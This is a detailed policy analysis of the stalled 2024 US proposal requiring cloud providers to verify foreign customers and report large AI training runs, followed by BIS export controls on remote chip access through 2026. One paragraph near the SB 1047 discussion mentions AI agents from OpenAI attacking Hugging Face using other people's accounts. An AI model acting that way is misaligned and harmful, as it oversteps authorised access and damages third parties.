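The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's longest complaint was about scope. The proposed rule covered products on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", a phrase it did not define. The coalition feared the rule could include blog platforms and online storage for family photos. It also worried about virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and hide the user's address. Many people under repressive governments rely on VPNs, and the preamble had said the rule would cover proxy services.

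The Motion Picture Association argued in 2022 for an even broader reading, which the coalition said included all domain registration services, online advertising and payment processors. The coalition proposed limiting the rule to software that can harm other systems and that the customer fully controls, so that choosing from a menu of templates would not count. Such a definition would settle most of the dispute, but the department would still have to decide whether to cover VPNs and other proxies, which both hackers and dissidents use.

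The coalition also objected that a reseller's customer list is a valuable business secret that the rule might force it to share with its suppliers. This fear seems largely unfounded for the identity checks, since a foreign reseller would have had to give its supplier a copy of its identification program, not its customer list. But it would have had to send reports on AI training through its American supplier, which might then try to win the reseller's customers for itself. The department could have let resellers file these reports directly.

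The rule also left unclear who counts as a reseller. A company that rents servers, builds an application on them and lets people upload files resells computing in a loose sense. The coalition asked the department to exclude such companies unless their customers could run software of their choice. This simple change would fit the rule's purpose.

### The cost to small hosting companies

One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. The company would have to hire an identity-checking firm, rebuild its sign-up process and store the records securely. The department's high estimate implies a one-time development cost of less than $10,000 per company.

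The coalition's figure comes from a single unnamed company that had a reason to estimate high. The department's figure is also hard to believe, because it leaves out software. Adapting an existing product would probably cost a small host more than $10,000 but far less than $1 million.

The coalition's comparison with banks is less useful. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, compared with the department's figure of $39. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews. Costs that high also suggest complicated business clients, who need much more checking than someone renting a small server.

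The number of companies affects the total cost more. The coalition noted that the Census Bureau counts over 17,000 entities in hosting and data processing, while the department assumed 1,837 providers in its high estimate. If all 17,000 spent the department's average of about $93,000 a year, the total would be about $1.6 billion. Many of them probably don't sell IaaS, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

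The coalition wanted to exempt products marketed mainly to individuals and small businesses, in order to protect small companies. But these products are the cheap servers that a hacker can rent with a card and an email address, so the exemption would remove much of the rule's value. The Chamber suggested a tiered approach, with lighter duties for smaller companies and less risky products. This is more promising, as long as the lightest tier still includes a real check.

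ITIF proposed reversing the rule's structure, so that providers with good security would get a broad exemption and the government would impose extra duties on those that neglected to address abuse. This would spare careful small hosts and focus on the companies that hackers prefer. However, ITIF did not explain how the government would identify the careless providers.

### Hackers with false or stolen identities

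The main argument against the checks, as in 2021, was that the hackers the government most wants to catch would evade them by using stolen identities or taking over other people's legitimate accounts. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, called the checks a "mere inconvenience" for sophisticated state-backed hackers. The institute expected hackers to invent American customers or pay real Americans to open accounts for them. Providers might then trust these accounts more than they should.

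Many opponents relied on the September 2023 report by the president's telecommunications advisory committee, which found that customer checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and warned that the market for false identities would grow to meet the new demand. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called the finding the opposite of the department's view and demanded evidence that the checks would work. But the coalition also quoted the committee's admission that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of ways to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones, so the finding was an expert judgment. Amazon's security chief had helped write the report. The committee left open introducing checks later, after the industry had developed a set of best practices.

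ITIF cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American critical infrastructure and kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The group used valid accounts, which shows that it is good at stealing credentials. But these were accounts inside its victims' networks, not cloud accounts it had rented. Volt Typhoon also relayed its traffic through hacked home and office routers, so it could attack without becoming a cloud customer. The example shows that some of the most dangerous hackers would never face the identity checks, but it is little evidence of how the checks would affect hackers who do rent servers.

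The Chamber cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2023 hackers took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to others in the same network, and two minutes in the fastest case. These figures are a reason to invest in fast detection, but they don't show that identity records are useless to investigators weeks later.

The best reply in the rule's preamble is that the checks were also meant to help investigators. A hacker who needs a new identity for every server may reuse a document, phone number or payment method. If an American opens accounts for a foreign spy, FBI agents can question and charge that person. This reply doesn't work for hijacked accounts, because their records identify only the victim. For those, the provider has to notice unusual behavior.

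The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also claimed that cloud services are no more dangerous than a used laptop connected to public Wi-Fi. But foreign hackers want American servers because a rented server in Virginia can make an attack look domestic and put it beyond the NSA's reach, which a laptop in a café in Minsk can't do.

Neither side could say how often the checks would work. The department had not estimated the benefit, and ITIF complained that after nearly a decade of national emergency over cyberattacks, the public still knew little about how hackers used American clouds. It wanted the department at least to collect baseline figures and later review whether the rule deterred hackers or only changed their methods. Providers have some of the best evidence because they regularly close abusive accounts, and they could have reported how many had false names, stolen cards or hijacked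 logins. Without such figures, the most reasonable expectation is that checks would hinder ordinary criminals, make state hackers somewhat easier to trace and do almost nothing about hijacked accounts.

Most of the industry preferred the abuse deterrence programs that the proposed rule offered as a route to an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted these programs to be the default requirement, with identity checks as the fallback. It suggested pausing the one-year deadline for setting up identity checks while a provider was building a deterrence program in good faith. The Chamber wanted the department to give written reasons when it refused an exemption, and wanted providers to have a right to appeal. These are sensible changes to a procedure that gave the department wide discretion, but investigators would still have poor records on the hackers that a deterrence program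 missed.

### Lost foreign customers

Commenters also predicted that foreign customers would leave American clouds because they would dislike the paperwork and the chance of American surveillance, and because foreign competitors generally don't verify identities. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected business customers to be especially sensitive because they would have to reveal their owners. ITIF thought AI developers would not want the U.S. government to know what they were training. The coalition and the Chamber warned that customers might move to less secure providers.

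The rule would partly succeed if it drove hackers to foreign providers. A hacker who switches from a server in Virginia to one in another country loses the legal protection that made the American server attractive, and the NSA can watch the new one. The harm would come from honest customers leaving too. None of these filings estimated how many would leave, and customers choose a cloud for many other reasons, such as price, speed and the software they have already built on it. Customers of cheap, simple hosting can move easily, so they would be more likely to leave than a bank that runs hundreds of systems on Amazon.

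The Chamber suggested applying the identity checks only to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting allies and trade partners. BSA proposed exempting the governments of lower-risk countries. BSA's exemption would reduce security little, since those governments are unlikely to rent servers to attack Americans. The Chamber's proposal would create a large loophole, because a Russian hacker could claim to be Canadian, and providers would still have to check customers who said they were Canadian to detect the lie. A country limit makes more sense for the AI reports, which would involve few customers and very large contracts, though a Chinese company could still order through a subsidiary in another country.

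### A threshold for reports on AI training

The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the rule's definition of a dangerous model covered almost every AI model, since most can help someone write a deceptive message. The coalition also said that providers can't monitor customers' work and have no way of knowing whether a customer is training a model. It wanted the rule to let providers rely on what customers told them.

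The Chamber, which had signed the same joint letter as the coalition, was more optimistic, saying that providers can normally see how much compute a customer uses, on which chips and for how long. It asked the department to exclude fine-tuning and to require a report only when a customer used a specific amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. BSA also proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

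The Chamber's test would have covered some customers whose clusters were too small for the 2023 AI order's interim test. At 40 percent efficiency, about 32,500 H100 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is about a third of the cluster size that the order's test required. But a customer who spread the work over five months on 20,000 chips would not have met the Chamber's test. The Chamber wanted the time limit so that providers would not have to report customers who slowly accumulated compute for other purposes.

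A numerical threshold would have addressed most of the complaints about vagueness. Many customers above it would be running models for users rather than training them, but the provider could ask which they were doing. The CSET (2024) comment also recommended a compute threshold, which the department would adjust over time. CSET and the industry groups agreed on the basic method, though the industry groups were much less enthusiastic about the reports.

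### What supporters wanted added

In its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the department to check proactively how well providers carried out their identity and deterrence programs. It also asked for reports on foreign customers whose models could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cited a separate national emergency over weapons of mass destruction as the legal basis.

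Covering biological models would have filled a gap, because the rule covered only models useful for hacking. But a provider can't normally see whether a customer is training on genetic sequences or photographs. If the department used the 2023 AI order's threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, 100 H100 chips would reach it in about a month. Providers would have to question many ordinary customers about their work or rely on them to volunteer the information.

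Copyright owners wanted the rule to cover domain name registrars and registries, and ideally to make them take down pirate sites' domains, according to RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024). Identity checks at registrars could have helped investigators, since hackers use domain names too. But taking down pirate sites has little to do with the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that the rule was based on, and would probably have needed another legal basis.

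Some of the objections came from the security industry. The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information about attacks, and the Cybersecurity Coalition both signed the joint letter against relying on identity checks.

CSET supported working with allies on common identity checks and, later, common reports on AI models. It argued that checks by American providers alone would not achieve the broader goal of reducing hackers' access to cloud computing. Common rules would also address much of the complaint about lost business, since a customer could not avoid the checks by moving to a provider in Germany or Japan. But the department could not write such rules alone. Allied governments would have had to persuade their own industries, and the German and Japanese groups that signed the joint letter had already opposed the American version.

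## What became of the proposed rule after January 2025

The Commerce Department did not publish a final rule in the almost nine months between the end of the comment period and the change of administration. On returning to office on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order. That ended the authority for the reports on AI training and the clearest authority for the duties of foreign resellers. The identity checks on foreign customers come from the cyber order that Trump signed in 2021, which he left in place. The department could therefore have gone ahead with much of the rule, but there is no sign that it has.

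### Missing from the list of planned rules

The Unified Agenda is a twice-yearly list of the rules federal agencies are working on. The fall 2024 edition listed the cloud rule at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). This means the department planned to issue a final rule as its next step, but the text may have been far from ready.

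The next edition, for spring 2025, did not include the cloud rule among the bureau's proposed, final or completed rules, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces. The department may have moved it to the long-term or withdrawn rules, which that article does not cover. The separate rule on reports from AI developers was still at the final rule stage, although it too was based on a revoked order. So either the revocation was not the only reason the cloud rule disappeared, or officials had not updated the agenda carefully.

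*Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists long-term and withdrawn rules but doesn't mention the cloud rule under either heading. However, the firm selects rules that matter to importers and exporters, so it could have left this one out.

Agencies normally send a significant final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review before publishing it. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists four rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 19 July 2026. They concern Sudan, critical technologies, drones and space exports, so a final cloud rule was not under review on that date.

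There seems to be no notice of withdrawal either, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still describes the rule as proposed and not yet enacted. The rule is probably dormant, and the department can leave it that way indefinitely.

Two other Commerce Department rules are easy to mistake for this one. One, a planned rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services" in the spring 2025 agenda, belongs to a program against technology supplied by foreign adversaries, so it concerns who sells cloud services to Americans. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the other, a draft AI rule on chip exports, in March 2026. In July 2024, BIS moved the regulations that the cloud rule would amend to the chapter that holds its other rules (BIS, 2024), so a final version would have a different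 section number from the proposal's.

### What the revocation removed

When Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, he ended the Secretary of Commerce's delegated authority over the training reports and the resellers. Congress gave the emergency powers behind those provisions to the president, and the secretary can use them only if the president delegates them by order. The revocation did not itself withdraw the proposed rule.

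Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The reports on foreign training runs were an obvious candidate.

| Part of the proposed rule | Order it rested on | Authority after 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | 2021 cyber order | Unchanged |
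| Exemptions for good security | 2021 cyber order | Unchanged |
| Special measures against countries and persons | 2021 cyber order | Unchanged |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 2023 AI order | Doubtful |
| Reports on foreign customers who train large AI models | 2023 AI order | None |

The department might still find authority for the reseller checks in the 2021 order, which lets it use the president's emergency powers as needed "to carry out the purposes of this order". It could argue that checking direct customers is pointless if a hacker can rent the same server through a reseller that checks nobody. Its fall 2023 agenda entry, quoted on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, already described the rule as covering "certain providers and resellers" under the 2021 order, but that may have meant only American resellers, which the proposed rule treats as providers. Opponents would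 also ask why Biden needed a new order if the old one was enough. I think they would have the stronger argument, though the 2021 order is vague enough that a court could side with either.

No similar argument works for the training reports, because the 2021 order is about identifying customers, and a report on the size of a training run does not help identify them.

The 2021 order has remained in force through two changes of administration. Biden left it in place when he revoked other Trump orders on taking office, and the orders Trump revoked in January 2025 were Biden's. In June 2025 Trump amended the 2015 order that declared the emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which suggests he did not want the emergency to end. Letting it lapse would remove the legal basis for the identity checks, but it would also undermine American sanctions on foreign hackers, so a president has a strong reason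 to keep renewing it.

### Finishing the identity checks alone

The department could probably finalize the identity checks and special measures without proposing them again. Courts let an agency change a rule after the comment period if the final version is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers of the proposal could have expected the change. Dropping part of a proposal usually meets this test. In their joint letter, eleven trade associations had asked the department to separate the AI reports from the rest.

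Officials had previously written a version without the AI provisions. The department sent its draft to the White House on 16 August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News, 75 days before Biden signed the AI order. The White House approved the proposal on 19 January 2024, so officials presumably added the AI provisions during the review.

A smaller rule that dropped the work of teaching foreign resellers and handling reports on resellers and AI training would reduce the department's high cost estimate by only 10.5 percent, from $171.7 million a year to about $153.7 million. Most of the estimated cost comes from the identification programs themselves.

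The smaller rule would be much weaker, though. An American provider would have to identify a reseller in Malaysia but not the reseller's customers, so a hacker could sign up with the reseller instead. The special measures would still let the secretary cut off a reseller that hackers used repeatedly, but only after the damage was discovered.

A proposed rule has no fixed expiry date, but the evidence behind it gets old. The department's cost estimate used business counts from 2020, and many new companies have started to rent out AI chips since 2024. The Treasury has also exempted American companies from the register of owners, which makes it harder to tell whether a Delaware company is foreign-owned. If the department ignored such changes, an opponent could ask a court to strike down the rule as poorly reasoned. A short second comment period would reduce that risk with little effort. The department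 would need one in any case to add anything substantial, and it would need a new order from the president before it could restore the training reports.

### Why the rule stalled

The department has given no clear public reason, so any explanation is partly a guess. The best documented one is that the Biden administration ran out of time. White House review of the proposal had taken 156 days. If review of a final rule had taken as long, the department would have had to finish the text by mid-August 2024 for the review to end before the administration left office. That was less than four months after it received 522 submissions, some of which raised problems that needed substantial work, above all the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

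But the department moved quickly on other foreign technology risks. BIS recounts that the office handling those risks banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 and proposed a ban on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars that September. It published the final car rule in January 2025, less than four months after the proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2025, which dates from the Biden administration, lists the car rule, but not the cloud rule, among the bureau's four most important planned actions. So the officials who had proposed the cloud rule apparently weren't treating it as urgent in their last months.

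Industry opposition to the rule is well documented, but little evidence shows what effect it had. It did not persuade the department to drop the rule in 2024, since the department still planned a final version in its fall agenda. It probably slowed the work, and it gave the new administration a ready list of reasons not to finalize the rule. The 2024 comments don't show whether cloud companies lobbied against the rule after January 2025.

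Trump's deregulation orders are a fairly weak explanation for the lack of a final rule. On 20 January 2025 he told agencies not to issue any rule until one of his appointees had reviewed it, which would have delayed a final cloud rule for a while. Eleven days later he ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. But that order exempts national security rules, and the department could have claimed the exemption for a rule aimed at foreign hackers. BIS has also kept writing new rules. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called for customer checks at companies that make synthetic DNA for federally funded researchers, so it did not oppose such checks in general.

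The office may have been short of staff, but this is an inference. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) promised rules to restrict Chinese access to American cars, telecom networks, drones and data centers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the rules on drones, routers and data centers among the department's long-term actions, which means it did not expect to act on them within a year. A staff shortage could explain that, as could a change of priorities or a wish not to disturb trade talks with China. The budget request does not include checking the customers of American clouds in the work the office wanted to do.

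The last explanation is that BIS decided to use export controls instead. It did eventually turn to them. The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips has its own "know your customer" component, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But this can't explain the early part of the stall, because the November rule came 22 months after the change of administration. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It therefore had no obvious substitute ready in early 2025. The export rule also doesn't address hackers who rent ordinary servers in the United States.

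The most likely explanation is that the Biden administration didn't finish the rule, part of it then lost its legal basis, and the new officials had other plans, so no one had to decide to drop it.

### California's computing-cluster clause

While the department was considering the comments, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which had its own customer-check requirement. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, mainly dealt with developers of very large AI models, but one section applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster much as the 2023 AI order did, with fast networking and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

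The operator would have needed written procedures for any customer whose compute was "sufficient to train a covered model". For the first years, that meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, or an expensive modification of such a model. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number
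- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat this before each later use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with dates and times
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The operator would have had to keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. Fines would have started at up to $50,000 for a first violation.

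This clause was in some ways better designed than the federal proposal. It covered both Americans and foreigners, so operators would not have had to tell them apart. Operators also would not have had to judge when a deal "could result" in training, because they would have questioned every customer who rented enough compute. Very few customers would have faced any checks, and companies could have supplied a corporate contact instead of an individual's details.

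The $100 million threshold was a weakness. At 40 percent efficiency, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.42 an hour, the same training run would fall under the threshold and the model would no longer count. The attorney general's access to records might also have conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can disclose to state as well as federal governments. The clause would have done nothing about ordinary hackers, who rent far smaller machines.

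Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He did not single out the customer checks. Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits the duties of cluster operators. Those duties were never central to the dispute over SB 1047, so they were probably dropped more to simplify the bill than because of any judgment on customer checks.

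### Proposals in Congress

US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed a similar duty in April 2024. Their framework would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI development to vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and to report large purchases or uses to a federal overseer. The senators turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate in January 2025.

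A law of this kind could cover American customers without relying on a foreign emergency, and it could create an exception to the Stored Communications Act, much as Congress authorized banks to report suspicious customers. The Commerce Department could not do either by itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is narrower. It would let BIS apply export controls to remote access, and cloud providers would have to check customers only to the extent that BIS required it.

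The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a poor argument for reviving the 2024 rule unchanged. OpenAI is an American company, so its providers would have had nothing to report about its training, and the agents used accounts that belonged to other people. The shutdown duty in SB 1047 is more relevant. A provider that could quickly stop everything a large customer was running might limit the damage if the customer lost control of its systems. But someone would first have to notice the attack and tell the provider. It is unclear whether any bill introduced since July would create such a duty.

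## Export controls on remote access to AI chips, 2025 to 2026

According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise companies that renting out computing power was a service outside the export rules. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia or Virginia. BIS changed this position in several steps, and in November 2026 it issued a rule requiring data centers outside the United States, and the companies that supply them, to find out whether they serve Chinese customers.

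### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last attempt, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled chips and models, and affected rentals only indirectly. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it was published on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It required licenses worldwide for advanced chips, with easier terms for 18 allied countries and limits on how many chips most others could receive. Data center companies could apply for a special status that let them import chips more freely if they met security and access conditions.

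The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. A Chinese company could still have trained such a model on rented chips, but it would have needed a license to export the weights to China. This requirement would have had little effect at first, because the largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's 2025 list had used about a third of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer could avoid the requirement by publishing its weights.

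Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. A few days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told his officials not to enforce it. Allied governments and leading American AI companies had argued that the rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). The replacement that BIS promised took 18 months.

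### Warnings about training for Chinese customers

On 13 May 2025, BIS published a policy statement that addressed cloud computing, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS considers it a "red flag" if a company supplies chips or services to an IaaS provider that will train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The supplier has to resolve this warning sign before going ahead, because the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List.

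In the guidance, BIS also reminded Americans of the limits on their support for such training, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). BIS was using its power over what US persons may support, the one legal route that researchers at CSET and CNAS had found in 2023.

The underlying prohibitions covered only military intelligence and weapons, and the statement set no compute threshold, so it fell far short of a ban on renting. A provider could still serve an online retailer from Shanghai after asking some questions and recording the answers. But a provider that ignored a published red flag would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't known.

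### A bill to give BIS clear authority

Congress could have settled the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. BIS supported the bill and the House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

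### Chinese buyers as checkers

On 15 January 2026, three days after the House vote, BIS published a rule that made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would deny licenses for these chips with a case-by-case review. One condition is that the Chinese buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop anyone barred by American end-use rules from using the chips remotely. Another limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what its seller ships for use in the United States.

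A Chinese cloud company would thus have to screen its customers on behalf of the American government. It has little reason to look hard for customers who work for the Chinese army, and American officials can't easily inspect its records. BIS could refuse it further licenses after a violation, but only if BIS learned of the violation. This is probably the hardest to verify of all the customer checks proposed since 2021.

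In May 2026, BIS confirmed that suppliers needed a license to send advanced chips to overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement dated from November 2023, but the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether it still applied. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not import the chips without a license, but it could apparently rent access to them from a Malaysian company.

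Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia would add about three gigawatts of data center capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for TikTok's owner ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

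### The license requirement of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule. It uses "super intelligence" where other documents use "artificial intelligence", following an executive order. BIS's announcement (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this unusual attribution as evidence of a split within the government.

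A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, among them Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon.

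Suppose a data center company in Japan orders 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips from an American server maker and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the Shanghai company would rent a total TPP of 15.8 million, and the server maker would need a license. If the Japanese company planned to rent out only 700, the total would be 11.1 million and this requirement would not apply. The server maker would still have to warn the Japanese company that a larger rental to such a customer needs a license.

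If the Shanghai company starts with 700 chips and asks for another 100 a year later, its total rises to 12.7 million TPP. BIS treats the change in use as an "in-country transfer", although no chip has moved, and the Japanese company must get a license. An operator that had no part in importing the chips must also get one.

The rule does not exempt American companies' data centers abroad, so it would also apply to a Microsoft site in Japan. BIS will decide license applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained which factors it will consider.

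### Checks on the customer's customer

Under the rule, a supplier must obtain enough information before shipping about how the foreign data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The supplier must also be able to produce this information. If the data center can't or won't provide it, that is a red flag, and BIS will presume the supplier knew the chips were for a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the problem before going ahead.

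This presumption addresses the weakness that CSET and CNAS had found in 2023, which was that a company was unlikely to have broken any rule if it never asked where its customers were. Under the 2026 rule, a supplier that doesn't ask may need a license by default. The rule also puts pressure on companies that American officials can't easily fine. For example, a data center in Thailand may be unable to buy chips if it refuses to explain how it checks its customers.

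The rule requires no passports, document lists or retention periods of the kind the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Suppliers and data centers must decide for themselves what is sufficient, so the checks will probably vary with how cautious suppliers are and how badly they need the business. The rule is also somewhat unclear about ownership. The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the diligence duty extends to any ownership or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) takes this as a sign that BIS may read "ultimate parent" broadly. If a data center's Singaporean customer has a large Chinese shareholder, the data center would have to report the shareholder without knowing whether the customer counts toward the threshold.

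According to BIS's preamble, the requirement also applies if a data center rents to a permitted customer that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to it. So if a British AI developer rents 5,000 chips in Norway and sells a model to a bank in Beijing, the Norwegian operator may be serving a restricted customer it has never heard of. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts to learn about their customers' customers.

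Such a duty could catch the intermediaries that Reuters found in Chinese tender documents in 2024. But it could also cover much ordinary business, because many companies now build AI models into their products. BIS has not settled how many of the British developer's 5,000 chips should count if 1 percent of its sales are to the Beijing bank.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For the H100, this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is almost the same. BIS thus avoids the ambiguity about precision that troubled the 2023 AI order's test. The threshold corresponds to

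12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750 from TechCrunch. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 758 chips perform

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

A customer that stayed just below the threshold would therefore need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2023 order would have required a report:

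| Total computation | Example | Time needed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² operations | INTELLECT-1 | 2.3 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations | GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 years |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations | GLM-4-Plus (estimate) | 3.8 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | Threshold in the 2023 AI order | 10.6 years |

The 2023 order's main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was a total for one training run, whereas the 2026 rule limits how much computing power a customer has at once. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for a single day performs only about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, a third of one percent of the 2023 threshold, but its rental is 13 times the 2026 limit. A customer that rents 700 of the chips stays under the 2026 limit even if it keeps them for a decade.

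A limit on capacity is much easier to apply. The operator can calculate a customer's total processing performance (TPP) from the contract before the work starts, without estimating how busy the chips will be. It also doesn't need to know whether the customer is training a model or running one for users, since both count. A customer with a large cluster can't avoid the limit by changing providers halfway through, because each rental exceeds it on the first day.

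The threshold's disadvantage is that it affects many customers who are nowhere near training a leading model. The 2023 order's test for a large cluster corresponds to about 101,000 H100s, 133 times the new threshold. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than twice that amount without a license as a low-volume order. If BIS only wanted to prevent Chinese companies from training the most powerful models abroad, it could have chosen a much higher number. But it also wants to limit how much they can run existing models, and a low threshold makes more sense for that.

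Customers can still split their rentals among data centers. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as if they were a single site. This stops an operator from treating one cluster as two separate data centers. But a Chinese company that rented 750 chips from each of ten unrelated operators could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 13 months, if it could train efficiently over ordinary internet connections. BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites itself, though the operators would not necessarily know about one another.

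Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also notes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add together the chips rented by separate restricted customers. If so, an operator with ten unrelated Chinese customers renting 100 chips each needs a license, although none of them could train a large model quickly. If not, 20 affiliates of one Chinese group might try to rent 700 chips each without a license. Counting companies with the same parent as one customer would solve most of this problem.

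### The exception for recommendation systems

No license is necessary if the data center provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems are AI tools that choose which products, videos or posts to show a user, based on past behavior or the features of each item. A system that can generate new content does not qualify. BIS reasoned that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other AI models.

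The exception could be valuable to ByteDance and to Chinese online retailers, which need many chips for recommendation systems. But unlike the capacity limit, it requires someone to know what the customer is doing. A customer could train a recommender and then a language model on the same cluster. The operator would bill for the same number of chips either way, and it normally can't look at the customer's code.

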